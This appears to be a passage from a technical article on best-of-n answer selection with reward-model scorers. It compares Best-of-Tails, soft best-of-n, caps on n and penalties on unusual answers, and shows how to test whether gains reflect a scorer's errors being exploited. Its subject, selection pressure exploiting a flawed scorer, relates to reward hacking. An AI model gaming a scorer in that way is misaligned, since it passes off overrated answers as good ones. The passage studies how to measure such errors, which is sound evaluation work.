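Best-of-Tails, which Hsu, Lei and Chen proposed in 2026, adjusts how cautious its selection rule is without using labels. According to Gui and colleagues, it estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is to choose a point between ordinary best-of-n and a pessimistic rule. It uses a standard statistic, the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithm of each top score's ratio to a threshold just below the top scores. The estimate is about 0.1 when the top scores are about 10% above the threshold, and about 0.7 when they are typically double the threshold.

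The shape of the score distribution can't show whether the top answers are correct. If the polished answers in the example were all correct instead of wrong, the scores would be the same, but the best policy would be to choose those answers whenever they appeared. A rule that uses only the scores has to treat both cases alike.

Gui and colleagues tried a cruder measure of this kind, the spread of the top scores. Its AUROC for predicting where a cap on n would help was 0.355, worse than guessing. This doesn't show how well Best-of-Tails would do. They couldn't test it directly because the public scores lacked the normalization it requires. But the same limitation applies to any method that has no information about correctness.

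### What it means when a cautious rule does better

If a rule that uses only the scores chooses better answers than best-of-n from the same pools, the highest-scoring answers must have been worse than those that replaced them. This is sound evidence that quality falls near the top of the ranking, but it adds little to an audit because the ordinary best-of-n curve would also show this by declining as n grows.

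A cautious rule may also do better only because it acts like a smaller n. Testing this requires comparing it with best-of-n at the best n, not the largest. Gui and colleagues made this comparison with a version of soft best-of-n that weights candidates by rank. They used half of the questions to tune it and to choose the cap on n, then tested both methods on the other half. On the six pairs with a bad top end, both gained 9.2 points over n = 32. Across all 65 pairs, the cap gained 0.85 points and the soft rule 0.68, which is not a significant difference. Soft best-of-n always needed 32 candidates, whereas a cap of one or two needed only one or two.

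The three methods are also close at their best settings in the example with polished answers: 93% for a well-chosen n, 94% for InferenceTimePessimism and 91% for soft best-of-n. The cautious rules' main advantage is that their accuracy doesn't collapse when the pool is much too large. That matters to an operator who can't choose n well, but they may not be able to choose β or λ well either.

A gain can also come from the labels used for tuning. If one of the possible settings is a random pick, the best setting can't look worse than a random pick on the labels used to choose it, however bad the scorer is. A fair comparison tunes n for best-of-n on the same labels and tests both rules on new questions.

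When a selection rule uses information besides the score, a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the scorer's errors were being exploited. Suppose a scorer assigns random numbers, a randomly chosen answer is right half the time, and the most typical answer is right 60% of the time. Penalizing unusual answers heavily enough would raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, even though the scorer never favoured wrong answers. The same objection applies to the penalty that Yu and colleagues use, to the earlier rule that adds a bonus for similarity to the other candidates, and to ensembles of reward models, which combine information from several scorers. Running the added rule without the score, as Yu and colleagues did, shows how much it contributes by itself.

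The scorer may still be at fault even if a more cautious selection rule doesn't improve correctness. If a model usually gives the same wrong answer to a question and the scorer overrates it, a smaller n, a softer weighting and a penalty on unusual answers would all tend to choose that answer again, because it is both typical and highly scored.
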